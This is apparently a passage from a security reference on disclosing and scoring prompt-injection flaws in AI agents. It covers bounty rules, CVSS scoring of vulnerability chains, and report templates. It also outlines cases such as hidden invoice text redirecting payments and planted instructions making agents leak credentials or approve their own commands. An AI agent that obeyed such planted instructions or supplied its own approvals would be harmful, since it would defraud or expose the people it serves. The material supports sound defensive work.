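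This is a good argument for telling the provider, but retraining only makes an attack less likely to work and leaves every unsafe sink in place. Developers of those applications won't hear about the weakness unless somebody tells them, and the private programmes make that harder. Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Secrecy makes sense for a method of extracting weapon instructions, but less sense for a trick that also makes agents misuse their tools, because the people running those agents would benefit from a warning.

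The main objection to inviting such reports is that they would overwhelm reviewers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. Once an ordinary bug is patched, as it usually can be, a reviewer can close every duplicate report. But a provider that trains a model against one jailbreak can't be sure the model will resist the next variation, and there may be endless variations.

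Reviewers are already short of time. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents both to find flaws and to write about them. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software programme. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. These figures cover vulnerability reports in general, so they don't show that jailbreaks in particular would overwhelm a programme, but a programme may have little spare capacity for findings that it can't easily verify or close.

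Some evidence points the other way. In the first year of Google's AI rewards, about one in six of more than 140 reports led a product team to make a change, a similar rate to that of its other programmes. But the rules excluded jailbreaks, so this is better evidence about well-scoped AI reports than about model weaknesses alone.

Anthropic's private programme gives participants a fixed set of questions, scores the answers for detail and accuracy, and admits people by application. The questions define success in advance, and the admissions process limits the number of reports. The same approach could work for prompt injection. A provider could publish a harmless test agent with a few forbidden tool calls and reward techniques that trigger most of them across many unrelated tasks. The provider wouldn't have to judge every screenshot of an odd reply, and finders wouldn't need to break into a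 real application to show that a technique works.

### When a vendor calls it intended behaviour

Even if a finder has a sink, the vendor may reject the report because it regards the dangerous step as a feature. Anthropic's bounty rules cover one such case. Claude Code, its coding agent, has a mode that accepts file edits without asking the user. In that mode it can change any file in its working folder, and other software on the machine may later run some of those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, and doesn't count it as a vulnerability. Its documentation for Claude Code also makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before they approve them.

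The argument for this position is that the user chose to let an agent edit a software project. They should expect the project's code to change, and a developer will usually run that code. If every such edit counted as a vulnerability, products couldn't offer a mode that allows them.

A finder could object that the user agreed to edits for their own purposes, not to edits that follow a stranger's instructions in a file the agent read. The mode's name also mentions only edits, and users may not realise that an edit can amount to running code. Microsoft accepted a similar sequence, the Startup-folder attack on Semantic Kernel, as a vulnerability. An important difference is that Semantic Kernel's download helper could write anywhere on the host and had no reason to be available to the model, whereas Claude Code's mode works within one folder and the user has to turn it on.

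Anthropic has the better case as long as the edit stays within what the user switched on, but its case weakens if the attack goes further. Under its own rules, bypassing Claude Code's permission prompt for commands counts as a vulnerability, though the company warns that a general fix is under way and that it may close new reports as duplicates. So a finder who expects this answer should look for a way the attack exceeds the user's permission, such as writing outside the folder or running a command that should have needed approval. If it never does, the report may still improve the documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 for that, whereas Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded flaws that only a documentation change would address.

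A company may also reject a report because someone else is responsible for the flaw. The same Microsoft bounty excluded flaws in agents that users had built insecurely, so those reports go to whoever built the agent. Microsoft directs reports about OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

### A procedure for the finder

Someone who has a model weakness and no known sink can work through these steps.

1. Repeat the attack in fresh conversations and count the failures. If it never works again, keep the notes and stop there, unless the single success exposed something serious.
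2. Ask whether the output does harm by itself. Private data, another user's messages, confidential model parameters and hazardous instructions that aren't publicly available all qualify. Report these now, without looking for a sink and without collecting more than the proof requires. Data and parameters go to the provider's security programme, and hazardous instructions go to its safety contact.
3. Otherwise, spend a limited time looking for a sink, in applications you have permission to test and with accounts you own. Check in particular whether anyone else sees the output and whether the model can call tools.
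4. If a sink turns up, report the whole chain to the owner of the application. If the unsafe code comes from a shared framework, tell its maintainers too.
5. If none turns up, find out how general the weakness is. Try it on unrelated tasks and, where the terms allow, on other companies' models. A technique that reliably makes a model follow instructions in documents, or call tools the user didn't ask for, is worth sending to each affected provider even if none of them will pay. State plainly that you know of no sink, and describe the kind of application in which the weakness would be dangerous.
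6. If it works only in your own session and yields nothing worse than rude or easily found text, use the product's feedback button. A formal report would take a reviewer's time and probably change nothing.
7. Before joining a private programme, read its confidentiality terms. Signing may prevent you from warning the developers of an application where you later find the missing sink.

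## Scoring the links and the chain

Whoever receives a report has to decide how urgent it is relative to other pending fixes, and many companies start from a CVSS score. FIRST, the nonprofit that maintains CVSS, designed it to rate single vulnerabilities, and the links of a chain can each score very low on their own. FIRST's guidance also allows a score for the whole chain, but the analyst has to make several judgement calls. When the chain runs through a model, one of those calls can change the score by more than three points.

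### The metrics

In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst describes a flaw by choosing a value for each of several base metrics. The abbreviated values form a string called a vector, which determines the score.

| Metric | Values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | How remote the attacker can be |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, High | Whether the attacker has to get past built-in security measures |
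| Attack requirements (AT) | None, Present | Whether success depends on conditions in the target that exist for other reasons, such as the timing of two operations |
| Privileges required (PR) | None, Low, High | The access the attacker needs beforehand |
| User interaction (UI) | None, Passive, Active | What somebody other than the attacker has to do |
| Vulnerable system impact (VC, VI, VA) | High, Low, None | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the system that has the flaw |
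| Subsequent system impact (SC, SI, SA) | High, Low, None | The same losses in other systems |

Confidentiality is about who can read data, integrity is about whether anyone can wrongly change it, and availability is about whether the system keeps working. The first five metrics measure how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the rest measure the harm. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

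Version 4.0 has no short formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups, had experts judge which groups were more severe, and ranked them with the method used to rank chess players. An analyst therefore needs a calculator program. Version 3.1 has a formula and is still in use, for example in the published scores for Semantic Kernel. It has no attack requirements metric, and its only values for user interaction are None and Required. Instead of version 4.0's subsequent system metrics, it has a scope metric (S), which is Changed when the flaw affects something under a different security authority and Unchanged otherwise.

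### FIRST's guidance on chains

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* includes chaining as guidance for analysts, not as a formal metric. Under this guidance, analysts list each distinct vulnerability with its own score and put the chain's score beside them. They may also name general types of flaw that often combine with the ones they are scoring, which alerts other users without giving attackers instructions.

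The guide's example has two flaws. Vulnerability A gives full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. Vulnerability B lets a remote attacker without an account run code with limited effects, but only if a local user interacts. An attacker who exploits B gains the access that A requires.

| Metric in version 4.0 | A | B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | Network | Network |
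| Attack complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | None | None | None |
| Privileges required | Low | None | None |
| User interaction | None | Passive | Passive |
| All three impacts on the vulnerable system | High | Low | High |
| All three impacts on subsequent systems | None | None | None |
| Score of the 3.1 equivalent | 7.8 | 6.3 | 8.8 |

The example has no scores. The last row applies the 3.1 formula to the same example in FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for that version.

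The guide's rule is to combine the least restrictive exploitability values with the most harmful impact values. Its own vector for the chain keeps B's passive user interaction, even though A needs no interaction. Applying the rule to each metric separately would give "no user interaction" and a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8.

The example is a better guide than the rule. Vulnerability A requires no user interaction only because its attacker is already on the machine, and a remote attacker gets there only after a user has interacted. A vector that combined B's network access with A's lack of user interaction would describe an attack that nobody can carry out.

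A requirement should be removed from the chain's score only when an earlier link satisfies it. B supplies the local account that A needs, so the chain no longer requires one. No link supplies the user's action, so the chain still requires it. In this example the entry link sets all the requirements, but a later link can add its own. In the medical assistant chain, the attacker creates the hostile reply alone, but a later link requires an administrator to open the conversation.

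### The medical assistant's score

Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* does not score the flaws in that chain, so the version 3.1 scores below are this reference's own assessment.

| Finding | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A script runs in the attacker's own conversation | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:N/A:N | 0.0 |
| Any user can open any conversation, if the loss of confidentiality is low | As in the first row, but with C:L | 4.3 |
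| The same flaw, if the loss is high | As in the first row, but with C:H | 6.5 |
| The chain | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H | 9.0 |

The script scores zero because FIRST counts only what an attacker gains, and attackers already control their own browsers. The readable session cookie also scores zero without a script to read it. 6.5 seems the better score for the open conversations. A Low rating fits a leak that is limited or that the attacker can't direct, but these conversations contain medical details and have predictable addresses, so an attacker could collect them all.

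To exploit the chain, an attacker needs an ordinary account and an administrator who opens a link. The attacker ends up with full control of the platform, so the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are all high. Scope changes because the flaw is in the web application but the script runs in a user's browser, which FIRST treats as a separate authority.

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards institute, has the formula. With *C*, *I* and *A* for the three impacts, each 0.56 when high, the calculation for a changed scope runs as follows:

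*ISS* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*) = 1 − 0.44³ = 0.9148

*Impact* = 7.52 × (*ISS* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*ISS* − 0.02)^15 = 6.048

*Exploitability* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI* = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.62 = 2.268

*Score* = 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.268) = 8.981, which rounds up to 9.0

The formula caps the score at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. When the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × *ISS*, the sum isn't multiplied by 1.08, and low privileges count as 0.62 instead of 0.68.

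The guide's rule of combining the worst impact values would fail here, because none of the separate findings affects integrity or availability and both would stay at None. The takeover depends on the administrator's authority, which the attacker gets only by using the flaws together. The scorer therefore has to rate the chain's impact by the result of the whole attack.

The chain is critical only because its score of 8.981 rounds up to 9.0. CVSS isn't precise enough for that difference to matter. FIRST accepted deviations of up to 0.5 points when it fitted the formula. NIST (2022) compared CVSS scores with scoring systems that exactly matched the recorded expert opinion, and found an average distance of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40.

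### Choices that change the score

Two careful analysts could still disagree by much more than that. Each row below changes one judgement in the chain's vector and keeps the rest the same.

| Judgement | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As scored above | None | 9.0 |
| Opening the page doesn't count as user interaction | UI:N | 9.9 |
| Anyone can register an account, so the attacker needs no privileges | PR:N | 9.6 |
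| The administrator's powers can't disrupt the service | A:N | 8.7 |
| An unreliable injection makes the attack complex | AC:H | 8.0 |
| The browser and the site are one system | S:U | 8.0 |
| The victim is an ordinary user with little to lose | C:L/I:L/A:N | 5.4 |

**Unreliable injections.** CVSS 4.0 is fairly clear that needing many attempts does not raise attack complexity. The attack complexity metric covers security measures that always stop the attack unless the attacker gets around them. The attack requirements metric covers conditions under which an attack may succeed only occasionally, such as FIRST's example of a race condition that may take several attempts to win. A model that follows a hostile instruction one time in fifty fits attack requirements better, although security is part of the reason its developer trained it to refuse. The classifier that EchoLeak had to get past is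 a better candidate for high attack complexity, because its purpose is to block attacks.

Version 3.1 puts both kinds of difficulty under attack complexity, so an analyst could reasonably choose High for an injection that an attacker can't make work at will. For the medical assistant, Low is still right because the saved reply works every time someone opens it.

**User interaction.** Finders often call an attack "zero-click" when the victim does nothing unusual. ferreiraklet, in *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, uses the term for a chain in which a user opens a company's chatbot and asks it a normal question. EchoLeak also requires the user to ask a question. In CVSS, a User Interaction value of None means that no human other than the attacker takes part, so neither attack qualifies. Both would be Required in version 3.1 and Passive in version 4.0. Passive is meant for limited,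 involuntary contact with the attacker's material.

The medical chain is closer to the line between Passive and Active. FIRST classes most stored cross-site scripting as Passive because the victim only visits a page that already contains the script. Following a stranger's link is a more deliberate choice, but the attack can also work when an administrator reviews a flagged conversation as part of routine duties, so Passive seems right.

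FIRST also lists "self" XSS, where the victim pastes in the attacker's text, as Active. Scoring the script in the attacker's own conversation as zero is therefore correct only if nobody else can be persuaded to paste the prompt into their own conversation. If a tester has shown that users would do so, the script can be scored as a flaw.

**The subsequent system.** FIRST counts a database that serves only one application as part of that application. By the same reasoning, a model that serves only the medical assistant is part of the vulnerable system, while a mailbox service that an agent can reach is a subsequent system if other applications also use it. When an attacker escapes a virtual machine, its host is also a subsequent system.

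Cross-site scripting is harder to classify. *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a discussion among XWiki developers, opens with a question about a FIRST example involving SharePoint. FIRST rates the losses of confidentiality and integrity as low for the browser, and finds no direct loss of confidentiality for the web application. Yet the flaw lets an attacker read restricted content on the site and change permissions as the victim.

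The objection is good, and following that example would badly underrate the medical chain, where most of the harm is to the platform. A more accurate CVSS 4.0 vector is AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:P/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:L/SI:L/SA:N, which scores the takeover as impact on the vulnerable system and the smaller effects on the browser as impact on a subsequent system.

**How far to follow the consequences.** FIRST tells analysts to stop at a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. Its guides compare two flaws that disclose an administrator's password. When a web server sends the password to a remote stranger, only confidentiality counts, because nobody knows whether the stranger can reach a login prompt. When an operating system reveals it to a local user, who can log in with it, all three impacts count. (In the 4.0 guide, the vector for the web server marks a loss of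 availability instead, which contradicts the text and looks like a misprint.)

SearchLeak, in which Varonis stole an email's title, fits the web server example. Stealing a title that contains a login code can count as a high loss of confidentiality, since even a small leak is rated high if it does direct, serious damage. The score shouldn't include a loss of integrity until somebody shows that the attacker can log in with a stolen code. Quarkslab reached an administrator's session, so the score for its chain should include the takeover.

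In an indirect prompt injection, the planted text may arrive over the internet without making the attack vector Network. FIRST uses Local when one system receives the malicious data and passes it to a separate, vulnerable system, as when a browser saves a document that a word processor later opens. An attack on an agent that fetches web pages or email itself would be Network. An attack on a coding assistant that reads a repository already saved on the developer's machine is probably Local. If the attack needs a user's action but no account, changes scope, and has high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, it scores 9.6 as Network and 8.6 as Local.

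### Agent frameworks and the two scores for Semantic Kernel

Scoring a flaw in a framework poses a further problem, because the framework's developers can't know what other people will build with it. For software libraries, FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case and state their assumptions. In its example of a library that converts images, the analyst should assume that some program will pass the library unchecked images from strangers over a network and run it with high privileges.

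For an agent framework, the equivalent assumption is that an attacker can influence the values the model passes to its tools, and that the agent has useful access to its host. This is realistic because many agents read email and web pages. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* cautions that "reasonable" means a plausible, high-impact case in line with typical use, not the worst case imaginable.

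GitHub scored CVE-2026-26030, the flaw that let a search value in Semantic Kernel run as code, at 10 in MITRE's record, while Microsoft scored it at 9.9. Both list the same CVSS 3.1 vector: network access, low complexity, low privileges, no user interaction, changed scope, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The formula gives 9.89 for this vector, which rounds up to 9.9, so the score of 10 doesn't match the vector. A score of 10.0 requires PR:N, which means the attacker needs no account. The sum then comes to 10.73, which the formula caps at 10.

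Microsoft's advisory contains both assumptions. One answer says that any authenticated attacker could trigger the flaw, while another describes an attacker sending a crafted value to an application "without needing to sign in". This may explain the two numbers, though neither organisation says so. Anyone quoting the published vector should quote 9.9. Under the library rule, PR:N and 10.0 would arguably be better, because it is ordinary for an application to let anonymous visitors search. But the vector would then have to change along with the score, or a program that recalculates the score from the vector would get a different number from one that copies it.

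The scope is also open to dispute. According to the XWiki post, FIRST treats the whole web server as one system in its example for Spring4Shell, an earlier flaw that let attackers run code through a web framework. On that view, Semantic Kernel's scope is unchanged, and the score for its published vector would fall to 8.8.

Teams that use the framework have to rescore their own applications. If the attacker has no account and must wait for an employee to ask the agent about a planted web page, the score is 9.6. If the application never uses the vulnerable filter, the score is 0. FIRST would let an analyst ignore unreasonable configurations, and MITRE's record includes advice against using the affected store in production. But that advice came with the fix, so it doesn't make earlier production use unreasonable.

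### What CVSS leaves out

A base score describes the severity of a flaw, assuming the attacker already knows all about it. The score doesn't include the likelihood of an attack, and the success rate barely affects it. Version 4.0 has a metric for whether an attack depends on conditions in the target, but an injection that works 2% of the time would get the same value as one that works 60%.

The omission is defensible because a base score is supposed to stay constant over time, while a success rate can change whenever the operator switches models, as the TicketOracle trials showed. Readers still need the rate to judge risk, so it belongs beside the score, with the number of trials.

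FIRST also places the number of affected customers, financial losses, regulatory duties and damage to reputation outside CVSS. A chain that can issue a $50 refund and one that can issue a $5 million refund could therefore have the same vector. Companies can adjust the base score for their own systems with environmental metrics, for example by lowering the impact where an agent runs with few permissions. Threat metrics adjust the score for the state of known exploits. FIRST asks anyone publishing a version 4.0 score to label which metrics it uses: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT with threat metrics, CVSS-BE with environmental metrics and CVSS-BTE with both.

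These adjustments go out of date. In March 2026, Microsoft lowered the Semantic Kernel score from 9.9 to 8.6, multiplying it by 0.91 because no exploit had been proven and by 0.95 because an official fix existed. An exploit is now on GitHub, so the 0.91 should rise to 0.94 (a score of 8.9) if the exploit is only a demonstration, or to 0.97 (a score of 9.2) if it works in most vulnerable applications. CVSS 4.0 no longer lowers the score when a fix is available, a reduction that had applied even to companies that hadn't installed the fix.

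CVSS is even less useful for scoring dangerous or offensive text from a model. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, recommends CVSS when an injection makes a chatbot look up another customer's order. It calls CVSS unsuitable for harmful or biased answers, because CVSS measures technical severity rather than harm to people and brands. Version 4.0 has a safety metric, but it covers only physical injuries that predictably result from exploiting a technical flaw.

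### Alternatives to CVSS

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to fill some of these gaps for agents. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an assessment of ten factors that may amplify the harm. *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, an article by the AI security vendor Lakera, lists autonomy, memory, interaction between agents and non-deterministic behaviour among these factors. A threat multiplier and a mitigation factor then adjust the result.

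The emphasis on what an agent can do is sensible, but it may count some harm twice. If an agent can delete a customer database without approval, the CVSS impact already includes the deletion. Non-determinism is also an odd amplifier for a chain, because it makes an agent harder to test but makes any single injection less likely to work. OWASP warns that the factors are ordinal, so a higher rating means more risk, but the steps between ratings need not be equal. Adding or multiplying such ratings can produce a number that looks more exact than the judgements behind it.

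An earlier draft, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, had a more basic problem because it multiplied nine AI-specific ratings, mostly on a scale from 0 for no known vulnerability to 1 for the worst. A system rated 0.9 on all nine would get a product of only 0.39, and a single zero would make the product zero, whatever the other eight were. Version 0.8 is better, but still too new to replace CVSS in a report.

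Microsoft (2023) extended its own severity ratings to AI systems to give outside researchers and its engineers a common way to discuss impact. One of the three categories it added, inference manipulation, covers attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. Microsoft bases the rating mostly on what the attacker achieves but also considers ease of exploitation, so an attack's success rate can affect the rating even though no formula includes it.

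Microsoft's Windows guidelines include a rule that resembles chaining. If a flaw combines with intended behaviour to produce a more serious type of attack, the flaw gets the more serious rating. If the same rule applied to AI products, a vendor couldn't lower a rating by arguing that the model was supposed to pass text along. Microsoft's ratings also don't follow the CVSS bands. It rates the Semantic Kernel search flaw "Important", its second-highest level, although the flaw's CVSS score of 9.9 is in the critical band.

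Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the number with a few questions for deciding how soon to act. MITRE's record for the search flaw includes CISA's answers, dated February 20, 2026: no known exploitation, not automatable, and total technical impact. The attack needs only one crafted value, but an attacker would first have to find applications that pass such values to the filter, which may explain the answer on automation. SSVC suits an operator who must decide what to patch this week. A finder usually can't answer all of its questions, since some depend on how the operator uses the software.

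| System | Result | Treatment of an unreliable attack |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | A number and a vector | May count as an attack requirement, with no rate |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A CVSS number adjusted for the agent and its surroundings | Counts non-determinism as amplifying risk |
| Microsoft's AI ratings | A level such as critical or important | Considers ease of exploitation, without a formula |
| SSVC | A decision about how soon to act | Asks whether attackers can automate the attack, not how often it works |

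### An early study of 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan, in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (December 2024), tested whether established scoring systems could tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 attacks, eight for each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data. They scored each attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, and found that the values varied little, especially in systems with fixed choices such as CVSS. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the systems' factors suit these attacks poorly and called for new ones.

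The researchers had three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) do the scoring, then combined the results and reviewed the reasoning. To check the method, they ran it on nine older software flaws with published scores and reported close agreement. The CVSS vectors matched exactly for seven of the nine, but the SSVC values matched completely for only one. Even the CVSS result may overstate the method's accuracy, because the flaws dated from 2014 to 2019 and the models could have seen the published scores in training.

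A simpler explanation for the low variation than bad metrics is that Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored attack techniques described in research papers, whereas CVSS is meant for scoring a flaw in a particular system. Without an application to examine, an analyst can't tell whether an attack needs a user's click or reaches an administrator's session or a database, and has to guess the values that separate one chain from another. For example, the script in the medical assistant scored 0 in the attacker's own conversation but contributed to a 9.0 when an administrator could open that conversation.

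## Writing a report that shows the whole chain

A score helps only readers who can follow the attack behind it. A chain is harder to follow because the developer who receives the report may be responsible for only one link and see nothing wrong with it. For example, a payments team sees that its system carried out the assistant's request, while the assistant's team sees that a language model misread a document, which they already knew could happen. The report has to show both teams how the two events connect.

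### The fields

| Field | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The harm and the trusting system | Staff often assign reports by title, and "prompt injection" sends this one to whoever looks after the model |
| Preconditions | The access, versions, settings and user actions the attack needs | The recipient can check whether their own deployment is exposed |
| Links in order | What enters each component and what comes out | A reader can see how each link makes the next one possible, and spot a gap |
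| Evidence for each link | A log entry, request or saved record, with the time | A reviewer who can't reproduce the last step can still confirm the others |
| Success rate | Successes, attempts, model version, settings and date | The reviewer knows how many failures to expect before doubting the report |
| Authority at the sink | The account or credentials the component uses | This limits how much damage the attack can do |
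| Demonstrated harm | The worst result the finder produced, and on which system | The recipient can separate what happened from what might |
| Scores | A vector for each separate vulnerability and one for the chain, combined as FIRST advises | The recipient can dispute one value without rejecting the rest |
| Owner of each fix | A team or company for every link | Nobody can assume that somebody else is handling it |
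| Shortest repair | The smallest change that stops the harm, and what it leaves open | The recipient can act today and plan the rest |

The finder also needs to mark every factual statement as demonstrated, inferred or hypothetical. "Demonstrated" means the finder made it happen on a named system and kept the evidence. "Inferred" means the finder didn't carry it out, but it follows from something they can point to, such as source code or a settings page. "Hypothetical" means it depends on a condition nobody has checked. The finder should give the basis for each inferred statement and name the test that would settle each hypothetical one.

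Marking claims as "demonstrated" or "inferred" also protects the finder, since a reviewer who catches one exaggeration may start to doubt the log entries too. Varonis' account of SearchLeak would have been easier to assess if it had marked the stolen email title as "demonstrated" and the account takeovers as "inferred".

### One case, reported twice

In this invented case, a company's AI assistant reads invoices that suppliers email as PDFs. It extracts the amount and the supplier's bank account and passes both to the payment system. A clerk opens each invoice, checks the amount and approves it. The payment system then pays the account the assistant gave it, without checking that account against the supplier's record.

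A tester working on a test copy hides instructions in an invoice telling the assistant to report a different account. The page still shows the clerk the supplier's real account. The altered details reach the payment queue for 6 of 40 test invoices.

A bad report might read:

> The model is vulnerable to prompt injection. Severity: critical. An attacker could take over your payments. Please strengthen the system prompt.

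The report will probably go to the team that runs the assistant. They add a line to the system prompt, try a hidden instruction three times, and close the report when every attempt fails. But if the instruction works 15% of the time, three attempts would all fail about 61% of the time even if the new line did nothing. The payments team, which could stop the loss, may never hear of the problem.

A good report takes longer to write but still fits on a page or two. The right-hand column isn't part of it.

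| Field | The report | What the recipient can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Title | An emailed invoice can redirect a supplier's payment because the payment system accepts bank details from the assistant unchecked | To send it to the payments team first |
| Preconditions | The attacker can email the invoice address and imitate a current supplier. They need no account. A clerk must approve the invoice. (Demonstrated) | Whether other offices with the same set-up are exposed |
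| Links | 1. The assistant reads text that the clerk can't see. (Demonstrated) 2. It reports the attacker's account instead of the printed one. (Demonstrated) 3. The payment system queues a payment to that account. (Demonstrated) 4. The next payment run sends the money. (Inferred from the payment code, as the test copy has no bank connection) | Which link to break, and whether to test the fourth |
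| Evidence | All 40 files, the assistant's output for each, and six queue entries with times | Whether to check link 3 alone, by entering a changed account by hand |
| Success rate | 6 of 40, or 15% (95% interval about 7% to 29%), with one hidden instruction and a fresh session for each file. Model version, settings and date attached. (Demonstrated) | How long to keep trying: 19 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it once, if the rate is 15% |
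| Authority at the sink | The payment system can pay any supplier up to $10,000 without a second approval. (Inferred from its settings page) | Whether to lower that limit today |
| Harm | Six payments queued to an invented account, and no money moved. (Demonstrated) An attacker may already have done this. (Hypothetical; compare past payments with supplier records) | Whether to start that search now |
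| Scores | CVSS 3.1 for the chain: 6.5, AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N. It falls to 5.3 if the unreliable injection counts as high complexity. The misreading alone scores 0. | Whether the sums at stake justify a higher priority than "medium" |
| Owners | Payments team: the missing comparison. Assistant team: the hidden text. Model provider: the wording of the instruction, for information. | Who has to start work |
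| Shortest repair | Hold any payment whose account differs from the supplier's record until an employee confirms it with the supplier. (Inferred) The assistant would still misread some invoices. | Whether to make one change now and leave the rest for later |

More trials would narrow the interval but wouldn't change what the company should do. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten invoices has about an 80% chance of at least one success at a rate of 15%, and a better than even chance at 7%.

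The tester left out a control case, an invoice that openly prints the attacker's account and contains no hidden instruction. The assistant would probably extract that account correctly, and the payment system would accept it. Then even a model that nobody could fool would not prevent the fraud if the clerk checks only the amount. Testing this invoice would show the assistant's team how much a more resistant model could help.

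### Labels for the links

A label from the weakness catalogue lets other people find the flaw, count it and recognise the usual fix. Three kinds of label may apply to a chain that passes through a model.

CWE-1427, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that put outside data into a prompt in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that data from the developer's directives. Analysts may file real vulnerabilities under this entry, but MITRE warns that another label may fit better if the root cause is a jailbreak or, as can happen with indirect injection, a third-party source that the application should never have trusted. The hidden text in the invoice is close to the third-party exception.

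CWE-1426 covers unvalidated model output and would describe the invoice case well, but MITRE discourages analysts from using it. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* suggests older labels instead: CWE-94 when output goes straight into something that runs code, CWE-116 when the application should have encoded the output, and CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injection. CWE-1427 is a narrower type of CWE-77, so it is usually the more informative of the two.

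The sink has its own label, and that is often the most useful one to the person making the repair.

| Sink | Label |
|---|---|
| Browser page | CWE-79, cross-site scripting |
| SQL database | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| System shell | CWE-78, OS command injection |
| Code evaluator | CWE-94, code injection, or the narrower CWE-95 |
| Template engine | CWE-1336, template injection |
| URL fetch | CWE-918, server-side request forgery |
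| File path | CWE-22, path traversal |
| Record lookup or business action | CWE-862, missing authorization |

CWE-862 fits the payment system reasonably well, because the system lets a supplier's bank account be changed without checking that someone entitled to change it has agreed. CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, may apply when the harm comes from a tool with more power than its job needs. MITRE's April 2026 list, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, gives "excessive agency" as another name for CWE-250. The list also includes most of the labels in the table, but not SQL injection, despite the prompt-to-SQL attacks.

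In the same document, MITRE defines a chain as a set of weaknesses that must be reachable consecutively to produce an exploitable vulnerability, and a composite as a set that must all be present at the same time. The invoice attack is a chain, because the payment system receives the wrong account only after the assistant has reported it. When MITRE cites real chains, it names the weaknesses in order within a sentence, for example prompt injection (CWE-1427) that leads to server-side request forgery (CWE-918). A finder can describe the invoice attack the same way, as "CWE-1427, leading to CWE-862", with a note that the assistant's output linked the two weaknesses and nothing validated it.

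### What real records leave out

Many CVE records label only one end of the chain. In a public vulnerability database, GCVE's page *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three records under CWE-1426. CWE-1427 is more common. GCVE's page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 records in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL's page of the same name listed 29 about a month later. The table compares the harm in six records with their labels.

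| Record | Harm | Labels | What the labels omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | Text on a web page makes an agent run shell commands | CWE-1427 | The command injection |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379 | A prompt makes an agent run Python without the user's consent | CWE-1427 | The failed consent check |
| Context7, CVE-2026-75130 | Planted instructions make a coding agent leak credentials and delete files | CWE-1427 | The agent's excessive access |
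| Mattermost, CVE-2025-31363 | An injected prompt makes a tool contact a server of the attacker's choosing | CWE-1426 | The unrestricted request |
| CrewAI, CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools fetch content from internal services | CWE-918 | The prompt that supplies the address |
| Eclipse Theia | Files in a repository replace the assistant's instructions | CWE-829 and CWE-1427 | The sinks, though the description names them |

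When only the injection has a label, a developer may try to fix the prompt and leave the sink alone. MoviePilot and Amazon's tool both had an approval step that the model could control. MoviePilot's command tool refused dangerous commands unless the caller confirmed them, but the model was the caller and could supply the confirmation. In Amazon's tool, the model could pass on a setting that turned off the request for the user's approval. A developer looking for this kind of approval flaw would not find it by searching for CWE-1427, which also covers flaws such as a chatbot revealing its system prompt.

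The CrewAI record has the opposite gap. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2286* (2026) lists only server-side request forgery, and *CVE-2026-2286* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, shows a score of 9.8. The description mentions search tools and addresses "provided at runtime" but doesn't identify who provides them. An operator whose server accepts no outside connections might conclude that attackers can't reach the flaw, but a document the agent reads could contain an instruction to fetch an internal address.

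Analysts can record both ends of the chain, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) allows several weakness types in one record. The description can add much more. GCVE's Theia entry, for example, traces the attack from the repository to data theft through an image and command execution through a task file.

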